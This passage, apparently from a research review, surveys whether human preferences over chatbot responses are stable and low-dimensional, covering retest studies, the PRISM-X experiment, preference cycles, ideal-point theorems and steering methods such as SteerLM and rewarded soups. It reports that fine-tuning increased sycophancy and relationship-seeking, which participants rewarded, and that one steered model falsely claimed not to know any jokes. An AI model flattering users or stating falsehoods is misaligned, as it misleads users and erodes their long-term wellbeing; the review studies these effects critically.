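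Survey researchers have run much larger retests. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option questions twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used a survey that repeated some questions after about four weeks. They subtracted each question's average answer, leaving only the differences between people. About 61% of the variance in these differences was stable, and 39% was noise. A general tendency to give high or low answers accounted for only 6 of the 61 points, and the other 55 depended on the question.

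Several questions could share an axis, since the 55 points would also include differences in a political outlook that affects many answers. But a statistical model with access to people's other survey records explained only 15% of the variance, or a quarter of the stable part. Either the stable differences involve many axes, or the records don't capture the most relevant ones.

### The PRISM participants two years later

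Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether preferences that people expressed in 2023 could still improve a chatbot for them in 2025. They invited the PRISM participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

- **Generic:** a small Llama model with no extra training.
- **Pooled:** the same model, trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences.
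- **Individual:** the same model, trained on the same preferences but with a learned code for each user. The code is a weighted sum of shared components, much like a reward built from a reward basis.
- **Prompted:** a small or large Llama model with a description of the user in its instructions.

Participants held four rounds of conversations: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial topic and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw all four responses and picked a favourite. They then talked to every model, ranked and rated the conversations, and said what they would pay for each model.

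| Model | Favourite first response | Odds of ranking first, relative to generic | Rating out of 100, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training produced about three-quarters of the gain in ratings. The individual model scored a further 1.5 points higher, which was statistically significant, but the difference between the two models in first-place rankings was not.

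The small lead fits Eldagla and colleagues' finding that most of what a model can learn about preferences is common to everyone. The lead may understate individual differences, because each participant had supplied only a few conversations, two years earlier. Kirk and colleagues also point out that the pooled model may adapt to people indirectly, since people with different tastes tend to ask about different things. But the two models were trained slightly differently, so some of the lead may be unrelated to individual preferences. As with PReF, giving each participant a model with somebody else's code would isolate the part of the lead that is personal.

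The participants' stated preferences had changed little. Kirk and colleagues showed them the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, while the share who used language models daily had grown from 5% to 32%. This is weaker evidence of stability than a retest, because agreeing with one's own words is easier than making the same choice again.

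Response length explains part of the results. The two fine-tuned models gave longer opening responses, and each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual model's lead over the generic one remained significant, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

Fine-tuning also increased sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking (presenting the model as a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63 points, as scored by GPT-5.4 on a ten-point scale. With length and other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for each extra point of relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues warn that both traits could harm users in the long run, so even a stable and widely shared preference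 can be a poor guide to what is good for people.

### Real users and simulated ones

Participants were not fully consistent even within a single round. They ranked their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of rounds. This comparison shows how much a person's favourite depends on the way researchers ask, but it is not a retest, because the ratings and rankings concerned the same conversations and came minutes apart.

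Kirk and colleagues used this figure as a benchmark for simulated users. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the models in that person's place. One version read the participant's actual conversations, and the other held its own. The table also gives Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

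| Compared with the participant's ranking | Same first choice | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulated user, participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The simulated users did much better on averages. Across all participants, their estimates of the four models' popularity correlated at 0.98 or more with the real figures. A simulation can achieve this without distinguishing between people, because swapping its predictions between people leaves the averages unchanged. Ahn and colleagues found that survey simulations also distinguish poorly between people. A person's earlier answers captured 58% of the stable, question-specific differences between people, but a language model's predictions captured only about 10%. On another of their datasets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3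 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1.

Simulated users also have biases. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time. Real participants only slightly preferred the model listed last.

These results weaken the case for PReF's six base functions, which Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's simulations of PRISM participants.

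### Preferences made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the judgments developers train on are not genuine preferences. They place judgments on a spectrum by how much each reveals about a person's values. Each of their examples is a set of two or more scores that one PRISM participant gave to the same response.

| Kind of judgment | What it reveals | Example |
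|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no view but answers anyway | Nothing | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | Something, but it depends on context | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the response or the task | Nothing | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
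| Genuine preference | The most, though the view may not be settled | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The term "non-attitude" comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed surveys in which the same Americans repeatedly answered the same political questions over four years. Many people changed sides, yet answers four years apart correlated about as strongly as answers two years apart. If people had gradually changed their minds, the correlation should have fallen with time. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and were guessing.

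Other political scientists disagreed. *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) found stable preferences by averaging many questions on the same broad issue. Averaging cancels random error. If the answers to ten questions correlate at 0.3 with one another, for example, their average has a reliability of 0.81. But averaging could not produce stable differences between people who were only guessing.

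Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed a position between these two, in which people hold several conflicting considerations and answer according to whichever comes to mind. In Jenke and King's experiments, people changed their answers 23% of the time, and better wording did not reliably reduce that rate. Jenke and King attribute much of it to randomness in how people make decisions, rather than to absent opinions or bad questions.

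A single retest can't settle this debate, because a 23% rate of change could mean that 46% of people guess and the rest always give the same answer, or that everyone has a real preference and expresses it 87% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues' own evidence has a similar limitation. They classified 44 cases from PRISM as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference. But they included only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so these shares don't show how common non-attitudes are. They also decided for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each response.

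Context could explain some of the changes. PRISM participants often rated several responses side by side, so the same greeting might score lower next to a warmer one than next to a rude one. If someone's scores for all the responses rise together, the preference pairs don't change.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the more inconsistent half of these annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than those excluded, on a 100-point scale.

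Ghafouri and colleagues based this result on ratings of prompts grouped by theme, such as privacy, rather than on repeated judgments. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. Someone who distinguishes mild privacy problems from serious ones would therefore count as inconsistent. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but not that the excluded people lacked real views. Most annotators' ratings varied less within themes than in random selections.

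### Indifference between close responses

People may also change their answers because two responses are about equally good. Someone who cares a lot about accuracy can still have no lasting preference between two accurate answers. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of AI answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually agreed. Forcing everyone to choose would have made some of these ties look like differences of taste.

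Weak preferences might also explain the result of an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Fifty people chose between AI responses and then explained their choices, but Wu sometimes showed them the response they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many justified the response they had rejected. This is good evidence that people can make up explanations on the spot. It is weaker evidence about their choices, because participants could no longer see the two responses side by side and may have trusted the label.

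### Judging the same pairs twice

Researchers could separate these explanations by having many people judge the same pairs twice. Suppose 100 people split 50–50 between responses A and B the first time. The table shows three hypothetical results from the second round.

| Source of the disagreement | Same choice | Switch from A to B | Switch from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | 96 | 2 | 2 |
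| Indifference or guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A new context that favours B | 70 | 28 | 2 |

The first round looks the same in all three cases. Adding a second round would not be enough to distinguish them if only one rater judged each pair, because a repeated choice might reflect a taste that everybody shares. Having many raters judge each pair shows the average choice and which people consistently depart from it.

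Separating indifference from guessing also requires pairs of responses that differ by varying amounts. Someone who is indifferent between close responses should choose consistently when the responses differ more in something they care about, while someone without any preference would keep switching. A "no preference" option would also help.

Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget, although a thorough retest would cost far more. Community Alignment already has many people's judgments of the same responses, so inviting some of those people back would provide a second round.

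Researchers could then count axes using only the differences between people that appear in both rounds. If the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the other, it adds nothing, on average, to the covariance between rounds, so any pattern in that covariance that is clearly stronger than chance would produce must come from something that persists across rounds.

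## Can one short list of dimensions cover every prompt and comparison?

Even if everyone's preferences were stable, a short list of dimensions might not describe them. What makes a response good can change from one prompt to the next. Choices can also be circular, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, so that no set of scores reproduces them. A theorem from economics shows that, in the worst case, describing people's rankings takes about as many dimensions as there are people.

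### Standards that change with the prompt

A prompt often leaves out what the user needs. Someone who asks for an explanation of inflation may be ten years old or may be revising for an economics exam. Pitis and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the prediction of a choice into two steps. The model first works out which contexts z are likely, then judges the responses in each one:

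P(A preferred | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(A preferred | x, z)

Suppose the two contexts are equally likely, and the simpler of two explanations wins 90% of the time for the child and 20% for the student. Overall it wins 55% of the time, so the responses look nearly equal even though each context has a clear favourite. Pitis and colleagues built the RPR benchmark from pairs of responses, each with two contexts that reverse the preference. They found that existing reward models did better when given a description of the context but didn't take full account of it. Differences in context may also explain why an informal tone wins votes on Chatbot Arena but loses them in PRISM.

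Such reversals don't necessarily require a longer list. As with the train time and the diagnosis earlier, either the weights change with the context or each quality splits into one version per context. Splitting ten qualities across 20 contexts could take up to 200 functions. A rule that sets the weights for each prompt keeps the list at ten, but the rule may be complicated.

MiCRo, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns such a rule from ordinary preference pairs. Its router gives each scoring function r_k a weight π_k(x) for the prompt, and training mixes the functions' predictions:

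P(A preferred) = π_1(x)·σ(r_1(A) − r_1(B)) + … + π_K(x)·σ(r_K(A) − r_K(B))

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang and colleagues compared MiCRo with a single reward on forum data. MiCRo predicted 72.6% of choices, compared with 70.7% for the single reward. But MiCRo's router gave the functions almost equal weights on every prompt, so the gain probably didn't come from adjusting the weights to the context.

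By contrast, the version with penalties, described earlier, gave its cooking function 88% of the weight for a question about letting chopped garlic stand before cooking. When a user asked why Norse paganism faded in the Marvel comics, where Thor is real, the fiction function got 82% and an academic one 18%. Yet this version predicted only 70.2% of choices, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the router often failing to pick the best function for a prompt. A single reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn different standards for recipes and stories without a router.

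OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) goes further and gives every conversation its own criteria. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks which ones a response meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. If a conversation has criteria worth 8, 5 and −6 points, a response that meets the first and the last scores (8 − 6) / 13, or 15%.

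Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) also produced a long list. It used a language model to analyse about 308,000 conversations with Claude and identified 3,307 distinct values in Claude's responses. Some, such as transparency, appeared across many subjects. Others depended on the topic, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice or historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events. Nobody in the study chose between responses, so it doesn't measure which of these values people want.

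### Do thousands of criteria reduce to a few factors?

A list of thousands of items can still have few dimensions if the items are strongly correlated. Grouping items by meaning doesn't test this, since two criteria about accuracy may be uncorrelated in practice. OpenAI's five groups for HealthBench's criteria (accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following) and Anthropic's five broad categories for its 3,307 values therefore don't show that either list has five dimensions.

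HealthBench's criteria are hard to test because most apply to only one conversation. Researchers could have many models respond to all 5,000 conversations and calculate which criteria the same models tend to meet. But with 20 models, the table of results would have only 20 rows, so its rank would be at most 20 no matter how many criteria there are. One factor would probably explain most of the variation, since stronger models meet more criteria of every kind. Researchers could use that factor to rank models, but not to determine what a model should advise a particular patient.

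Criteria that apply to every task are easier to test. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks by AI agents on five criteria. The correlations between criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60. The paper takes this as a sign of two or three factors but doesn't report a factor analysis. If every correlation were exactly 0.60, Kaiser's rule would count only one dimension.

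Correlated criteria can still matter separately. The same paper found that, at some point on the scale, each of the five criteria affected whether work was acceptable, partly because a low score on one could block acceptance. Data integrity and correct execution correlated at 0.74, but a client needs both, and a report can have sound data and a wrong calculation.

Factor analysis also reduces long questionnaires to far fewer dimensions, but how many depends on the rule used. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) started with 103 survey items. Kaiser's rule gave eight factors, parallel analysis gave six, and the scree plot bent after two. The researchers kept two, which they named value understanding and value manifestation. They then removed 32 items that related too weakly to the factors and 56 that related to both, which is part of why the remaining 15 fit two factors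 neatly.

Petrova and colleagues reduced 30 ratings of AI models to four factors. They also tried three and five, but both gave impossible results, in which the factors explained more than 100% of the variance in some ratings. This is a reason to prefer four factors to three or five, but it could also mean that some of the 30 scales were nearly duplicates.

These results suggest that ratings of general qualities reduce to a few factors. They don't show that criteria written for individual prompts would too, because none of these studies tested such criteria. Even if "accuracy" were a single dimension, scoring it would require different knowledge for each medical question. HealthBench's thousands of criteria might then be instructions for measuring a few qualities, but a model would still need those instructions to measure them.

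### Choices that go in circles

A short list can also fail on a single prompt. Suppose three responses have the following scores, and a person always prefers whichever of two responses scores better on more qualities.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A person who picks whichever response is better on at least two of three qualities can have circular preferences. If A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and warmth, and C beats A on clarity and warmth, the person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. To reproduce these choices, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Adding functions to the reward basis doesn't help, because a weighted sum still gives each response one score per person. The cycle comes from the rule that combines the three qualities, which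 already cover everything that matters to the person.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if no member's preferences do. Suppose three people rank the responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a single reward can agree with the majority on every pair only if the majority's preferences contain no such cycle. Giving each person a separate reward solves the problem, since each of the three rankings is consistent.

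A majority cycle also shows that people differ along at least two axes. Suppose an odd number of people have consistent preferences and differ along only one axis. For any two responses, there is a point on the axis where preferences switch, and everyone on the same side of it makes the same choice. The majority therefore always includes the person in the middle, so its choices match that person's ranking, which has no cycles.

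A single chooser's preferences can also look cyclic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studied choices made by language models and found that apparent cycles can come from a model switching between several orderings, each consistent. A person who sometimes thinks mainly about accuracy and sometimes about warmth could look cyclic for the same reason.

### The General Preference Model

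Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed a reward model that can represent cycles. Their General Preference Model gives each response a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle at an angle θ, and the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two angles:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sin(θ_A − θ_B))

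If A is at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°, then A is 120° ahead of B, B is 120° ahead of C, and C is 120° ahead of A, continuing around the circle. Since sin 120° is about 0.87, each response beats the one it is ahead of with probability σ(0.87), or about 70%. The trained model divides the sine by 0.1, which raises the probability above 99.9%. If the responses are close together, at 40°, 20° and 0°, the one with the largest angle beats both others and there is no cycle.

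The full model places each response in several planes and weights each plane according to the prompt, so it can represent preferences that depend on the prompt as well as preferences that form cycles. With enough planes, it can reproduce any pattern of preferences among a fixed set of responses. It also needs only one vector per response, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process every pair separately.

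The General Preference Model did better than a single score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

| Underlying language model | Single score | Two dimensions | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 80.3% | 82.3% (six dimensions) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.9% (eight dimensions) |

This is weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic. Each RewardBench prompt has one better and one worse response, and a single score can in principle get every such pair right. The improvement must come from something other than cyclic preferences, such as easier training or the weights that depend on the prompt. Two dimensions gave most of the gain, and adding more did not always help. With Gemma, accuracy fell from 82.3% with six dimensions to 81.0% with eight.

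Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on four datasets of cyclic preferences. It predicted 100% of the choices, while a single score predicted 50% to 63%. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs right in a cycle of three responses, so it could not have exceeded 67%. But the researchers created these cycles from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. The test therefore shows that the model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show whether people's choices contain them.

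The results for training chatbots were also mixed. In one comparison, a chatbot trained with the General Preference Model won 48.3% of contests against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 44.2% for a chatbot trained with a single score. But the first chatbot's responses were about 20% longer. When adjusted for length, its win rate was 37.7%, below the other chatbot's 42.2%.

### How common are cycles?

A single score per response can fail to fit preferences even when they contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B with probability 73%, and B beats C with probability 73%. Each probability corresponds to a score difference of 1, so A should score 2 higher than C and beat it 88% of the time. If A beats C only 62% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.5, the ranking is still consistent, but no set of scores reproduces all three probabilities.

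Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* splits any such pattern into a part that fits a single score and a cyclic part. In this example, the first part puts A ahead of B by 0.5, B ahead of C by 0.5 and A ahead of C by 1. The cyclic part adds 0.5 to A over B, B over C and C over A. An actual cycle appears only when the cyclic part is strong enough to reverse one of the choices. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same kind of split to language models.

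The number of dimensions available to the cyclic part grows quickly with the number of responses. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and their scores supply nine independent differences, which leaves 36 dimensions for cyclic patterns. How many of these dimensions matter in real preferences is an empirical question, and Singh and Davidov note that researchers disagree about how common intransitive choices are.

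The available counts of cycles come mostly from data on food, jokes and elections. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) and *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) both check every possible set of three options for cycles. The first paper counts each set twice, once for each direction a cycle could run, so the table doubles its percentages to make them comparable with the second paper's.

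| Data | Options | Sets of three that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi, small set | 10 | 0% |
| Seven elections | 10–16 | 0–6% |
| Jokes, Makhijani and Ugander | 100 | 0.06% |
| Jokes, Duan and colleagues | 100 | 3.5% |
| Sushi, large set | 100 | 54% |

The 54% probably includes ties, because among 100 options with a clear winner in every pair, at most 26% of sets of three can form a cycle. Ties are likely here because the data contain only about five comparisons per pair. The smaller sushi dataset has more than 2,000 per pair and no cycles. Allowing for cycles raised accuracy on the large dataset only from 65.8% to 65.9%, and the gain should have been much larger if half the cycles were real.

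The two results for jokes differ by a factor of about 60, although both use ratings from the same source. The treatment of near-ties might explain why Duan and colleagues got the higher figure. A shortage of data doesn't explain it, because they used more comparisons.

Makhijani and Ugander suggest that cycles are rare in contests because an athlete who is good at attacking is usually good at defending too, while a cycle requires competitors with different strengths. Similarly, if accurate AI responses also tend to be clear and complete, as the HelpSteer ratings suggest, one response will often be better on every quality, and the rule for combining the qualities won't matter. Cycles should be more common among responses of similar overall quality that make different trade-offs, like A, B and C in the table of scores.

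The main datasets of preferences over AI responses can't show whether individuals have cyclic preferences. PRISM participants rated responses on a single scale, and ratings on one scale can't form a cycle. In Community Alignment, people picked the best of four responses and never compared the other three with one another. A Chatbot Arena visitor normally sees just two answers to a prompt. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measured cycles in choices between AI responses, but the judges were language models. One small Llama model had a cycle rate of 10.8% when judging overall quality and 8.5% when judging how well responses followed instructions.

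To measure cycles in people's preferences, researchers would have to ask the same person to compare A with B, B with C and C with A. They would also have to repeat the comparisons, because someone who chooses at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

### The ideal-point theorem

PAL, described earlier, gives each person an ideal point in a space of responses and assumes that they prefer whichever response is nearest to it. Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2007), in *Euclidean preferences*, worked out how many dimensions such a space needs in order to fit any possible set of rankings. For n people and m options, the answer is

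the smaller of n and m − 1, or in some cases the smaller of n − 1 and m − 1

We can see why this many dimensions are enough by building the space. With three options, we can put them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each of the six possible rankings then has its own region of the plane, so we can put each person's ideal point in the region that matches their ranking. Four options form a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions, and each further option adds one more dimension. Alternatively, we can give each person an axis, arrange the options along it in that person's order, and put their ideal point far out at the favourite's end. This takes n dimensions for n people, however many options there are.

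The three people in Condorcet's paradox show why fewer dimensions can fail. Their rankings are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, so each response is somebody's last choice. But if the three responses lie on a line, the middle one is never the farthest from anyone, so it can't be anyone's last choice, and no arrangement on the line fits all three people. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, explain that k people who rank k options in this rotating order never fit in k − 2 dimensions. Ten such people ranking ten options therefore need at least nine dimensions.

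The two versions of the formula differ because the answer for a small group depends on how many options it ranks. *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2022) shows that any three people who rank six options fit in a plane, but some groups of three who rank eight options do not. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) lists the exact boundary as an open problem.

The theorem implies that three dimensions are always enough when people rank four responses to one prompt, even if a million people rank them. If 1,000 people rank 10,000 responses, the worst case needs about 1,000 dimensions. Weighted sums have a similar limit. A table of scores with a row for each person and a column for each of m responses has a rank no greater than the number of people. Subtracting each person's score for one response from all their scores preserves their ranking and makes that response's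 column zero, so the rank is then also at most m − 1.

A worst case doesn't show what real preferences are like. Thorburn and colleagues prove a stronger result, that almost no set of rankings fits in a few dimensions when there are many people and options. Even the best arrangement can then put at least 7% of pairs in the wrong order. But they assume that every ranking is equally likely, as if people had nothing in common. They point out that real rankings aren't distributed this way, and that it's unclear how this affects their results.

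*Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová) tested real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. It proved that 91.5% of the datasets do not fit exactly in a plane. But a plane could fit most of the voters in these datasets. The table shows the share of voters who fitted, next to the largest share of all possible rankings that a plane can hold. The second figure follows from a formula in the paper.

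| Candidates | Possible rankings | Most that fit in a plane | Voters who fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 46 (38%) | 87% |
| 6 | 720 | 101 (14%) | 58% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 197 (4%) | 60% |

If very many people ranked seven candidates at random, a plane could fit only about 4% of their rankings. In the real data it fitted 60%, so these voters' rankings had much more in common than random ones. Part of the difference may come from small datasets, since a few rankings are easier to fit than thousands.

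The test is also strict. With seven candidates, a voter fits only if all 21 pairs are in the right order. A voter with one pair out of order counts as a failure, even though a reward model with the same two dimensions would predict 20 of that voter's 21 choices correctly.

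## If a few axes suffice, how is a model steered along them?

If people's preferences over AI responses fit on a few axes, a developer has to find out where each user stands on every axis and make the model write accordingly. Both tasks get harder quickly as the number of axes grows.

### Why few axes are cheap

When someone picks one of two responses, the choice carries at most one bit of information, enough to rule out half of the remaining possibilities. If each axis has eight settings, six axes allow 8⁶ = 262,144 profiles. Identifying one takes at least 18 comparisons, because 2¹⁸ is also 262,144. With 50 axes, it takes at least 150.

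Real choices carry less than one bit because people are inconsistent. If a choice matches the person's preference 80% of the time, it carries at most 0.28 bits, which raises the minimum to about 65 comparisons for six axes and 540 for 50. Community Alignment participants averaged 65 choices, although they chose among four responses instead of two. The minimum is lower if most people have similar profiles, because a developer can start from the average and look only for departures from it.

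### Asking for particular values

An early method lets users request a value for each attribute. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, used seven attributes, including quality, humor and toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 9. Training took four steps:

1. They trained a model on human ratings to predict the seven values from a prompt and a response.
2. This model rated conversations from other datasets.
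3. They fine-tuned a language model to write each response, given the prompt and the response's seven values.
4. The language model wrote new responses with quality set to 9. The first model rated these, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model again on the results.

The language model can learn from bad responses without imitating them, because their low values label them as bad. A user steers the model by changing the values it is given.

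The settings had uneven effects. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke inappropriate answers, raising toxicity from 0 to 9 increased an automated toxicity score from 0.063 to 0.104, and more than half of the increase came between settings 0 and 3. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humor set to 9, but at 6 or below it falsely replied that it didn't know any.

A model trained with *SteerLM* can still produce responses that don't have the requested attribute values. *HelpSteer2* describes a second version of the method, which generates several responses to each prompt and trains the model to favour those whose predicted attributes are closer to the requested values.

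Developers also have to choose the attributes before training, so adding one later means training again. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Steerable by Design* by giving a model 844 controls from the start of its training. Each control stands for a group of related features that a sparse autoencoder found in another language model. Users can turn each control on or off, or leave it unset. The settings reach the model through a separate channel that conversation text can't change.

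The system translates a one-sentence description into settings for its 844 controls, so users don't have to set them by hand. The translation is rough. On concepts the system hadn't seen, its settings had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with settings fitted to labelled examples, though simply matching the user's sentence to descriptions of the controls gave only 0.03. The three-billion-parameter model could be steered about as strongly as Qwen2.5-3B and resisted adversarial prompts much better.

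### Averaging models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each reward, then average the copies' parameters:

θ = λ_1·θ_1 + … + λ_K·θ_K

Here θ_k stands for all the parameters of the copy trained on reward k, and the λs are shares that add up to 1. For a user who cares mostly about factual accuracy, the copy trained on the accuracy reward makes up a large share of the average.

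The older alternative was to train a new model for every combination of rewards. If each reward's share varies in steps of 10%, this takes 11 models for two rewards, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. A rewarded soup takes only one model per reward.

Averaging works here because all the copies start from the same trained model and stay close to it. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated neural networks would usually produce a useless one. Rame and colleagues found that an averaged model usually scores at least as well on each reward as the copies do on average. On two summarization tasks, the averaged models also came close to separately trained models. On a measure of how far each method fell short of ideal scores, the averaged models got 0.367 for news articles and 1.176 for Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for the separately trained models.

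### Choosing a direction

In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that a *SteerLM* user can request an impossible combination, such as a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in very few words, and that the model's output may then be unpredictable. Their method, directional preference alignment, has users choose a direction instead of a target. Some available response is always the best in a given direction, so users can't request an impossible combination.

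A direction v is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, and a response's reward is the weighted sum of its scores. Suppose response A scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, while B scores 60 and 40. A user who cares only about helpfulness has v = (1, 0) and gets A. A user who also wants brevity might have v = (0.8, −0.6). A's reward is then 56 − 36 = 20 and B's is 48 − 24 = 24, so this user gets B.

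Wang and colleagues put a direction into the model's instructions and had it write 16 responses. They kept the one with the highest reward in that direction and fine-tuned the model on it. They did this for five directions per prompt and repeated the whole process four times. Because the direction is in the instructions, a single model serves every user, whereas a rewarded soup requires storing a copy of the model for each reward.

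Steering can't be better than the reward model that defines the axes. According to the reward model used in training, the new model offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than either *SteerLM* or ordinary DPO, but GPT-4 Turbo judged its responses only about as good as the DPO model's.

### Combining rewards during generation

Several methods from 2025 and 2026, including *PARM* (2025), leave the main model unchanged and steer it while it writes. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. In these methods, reward models also assign probabilities to the next token, and the system multiplies them all together:

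P(token) ∝ P_base(token) · P_1(token)^(α_1/β) · … · P_K(token)^(α_K/β)

The α's are the user's weights on the rewards, which add up to 1, and a smaller β gives the rewards more influence. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the main model gives each 50%. A reward model for conciseness gives the first token 80%, and one for friendliness gives it 30%. If β is 1 and the user weights the two equally, the first token's probability is 57%. If the user instead puts 0.9 on conciseness and 0.1 on friendliness, it rises to 76%.

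*UniARM* compares five methods on the resources they need and how well they trade off helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column shows hypervolume, which is larger when a method achieves good combinations of the two scores over a range of user weights.

| Method | Models to train for K objectives | Models to run | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | K chatbots | 1 | 68.5 |
| MOD, which combines the outputs of several chatbots | K chatbots | K | 88.7 |
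| GenARM, with separate reward models | K reward models | K + 1 | 97.7 |
| PARM | 1 reward model | 2 | 109.0 |
| UniARM | 1 reward model | 2 | 129.2 |

Using one reward model for all objectives also saves time. With three objectives, GenARM took 18.6 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while PARM and UniARM each took 8.7. A reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter model could steer a 65-billion-parameter language model, which would be expensive to retrain.

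These tests cover only two or three objectives, and the scores come from other reward models, not people. Higher scores also don't always mean better steering. *UniARM* averages each response's scores using the user's weights and reaches 3.58, but a model that ignored those weights and always scored 4 on both objectives would get 4.

Developers still have to train a reward model for each new objective. *MATO* (2026) criticizes this requirement and uses objectives that users write in plain language, such as "use concise language", with a weight for each.

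### What weighted sums miss

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the usual way to combine rewards, a weighted sum in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Some reasonable preferences don't fit this form. Suppose someone has had bad medical news, and three possible responses have these scores:

| Response | Frankness | Comfort | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0 | w_1 |
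| Soothing | 0 | 1 | w_2 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Since the weights add up to 1, the larger one is at least 0.5. Either the blunt or the soothing response therefore beats the compromise, whatever the weights. Yet some people would want the compromise, because it is the only response that has some of both qualities.

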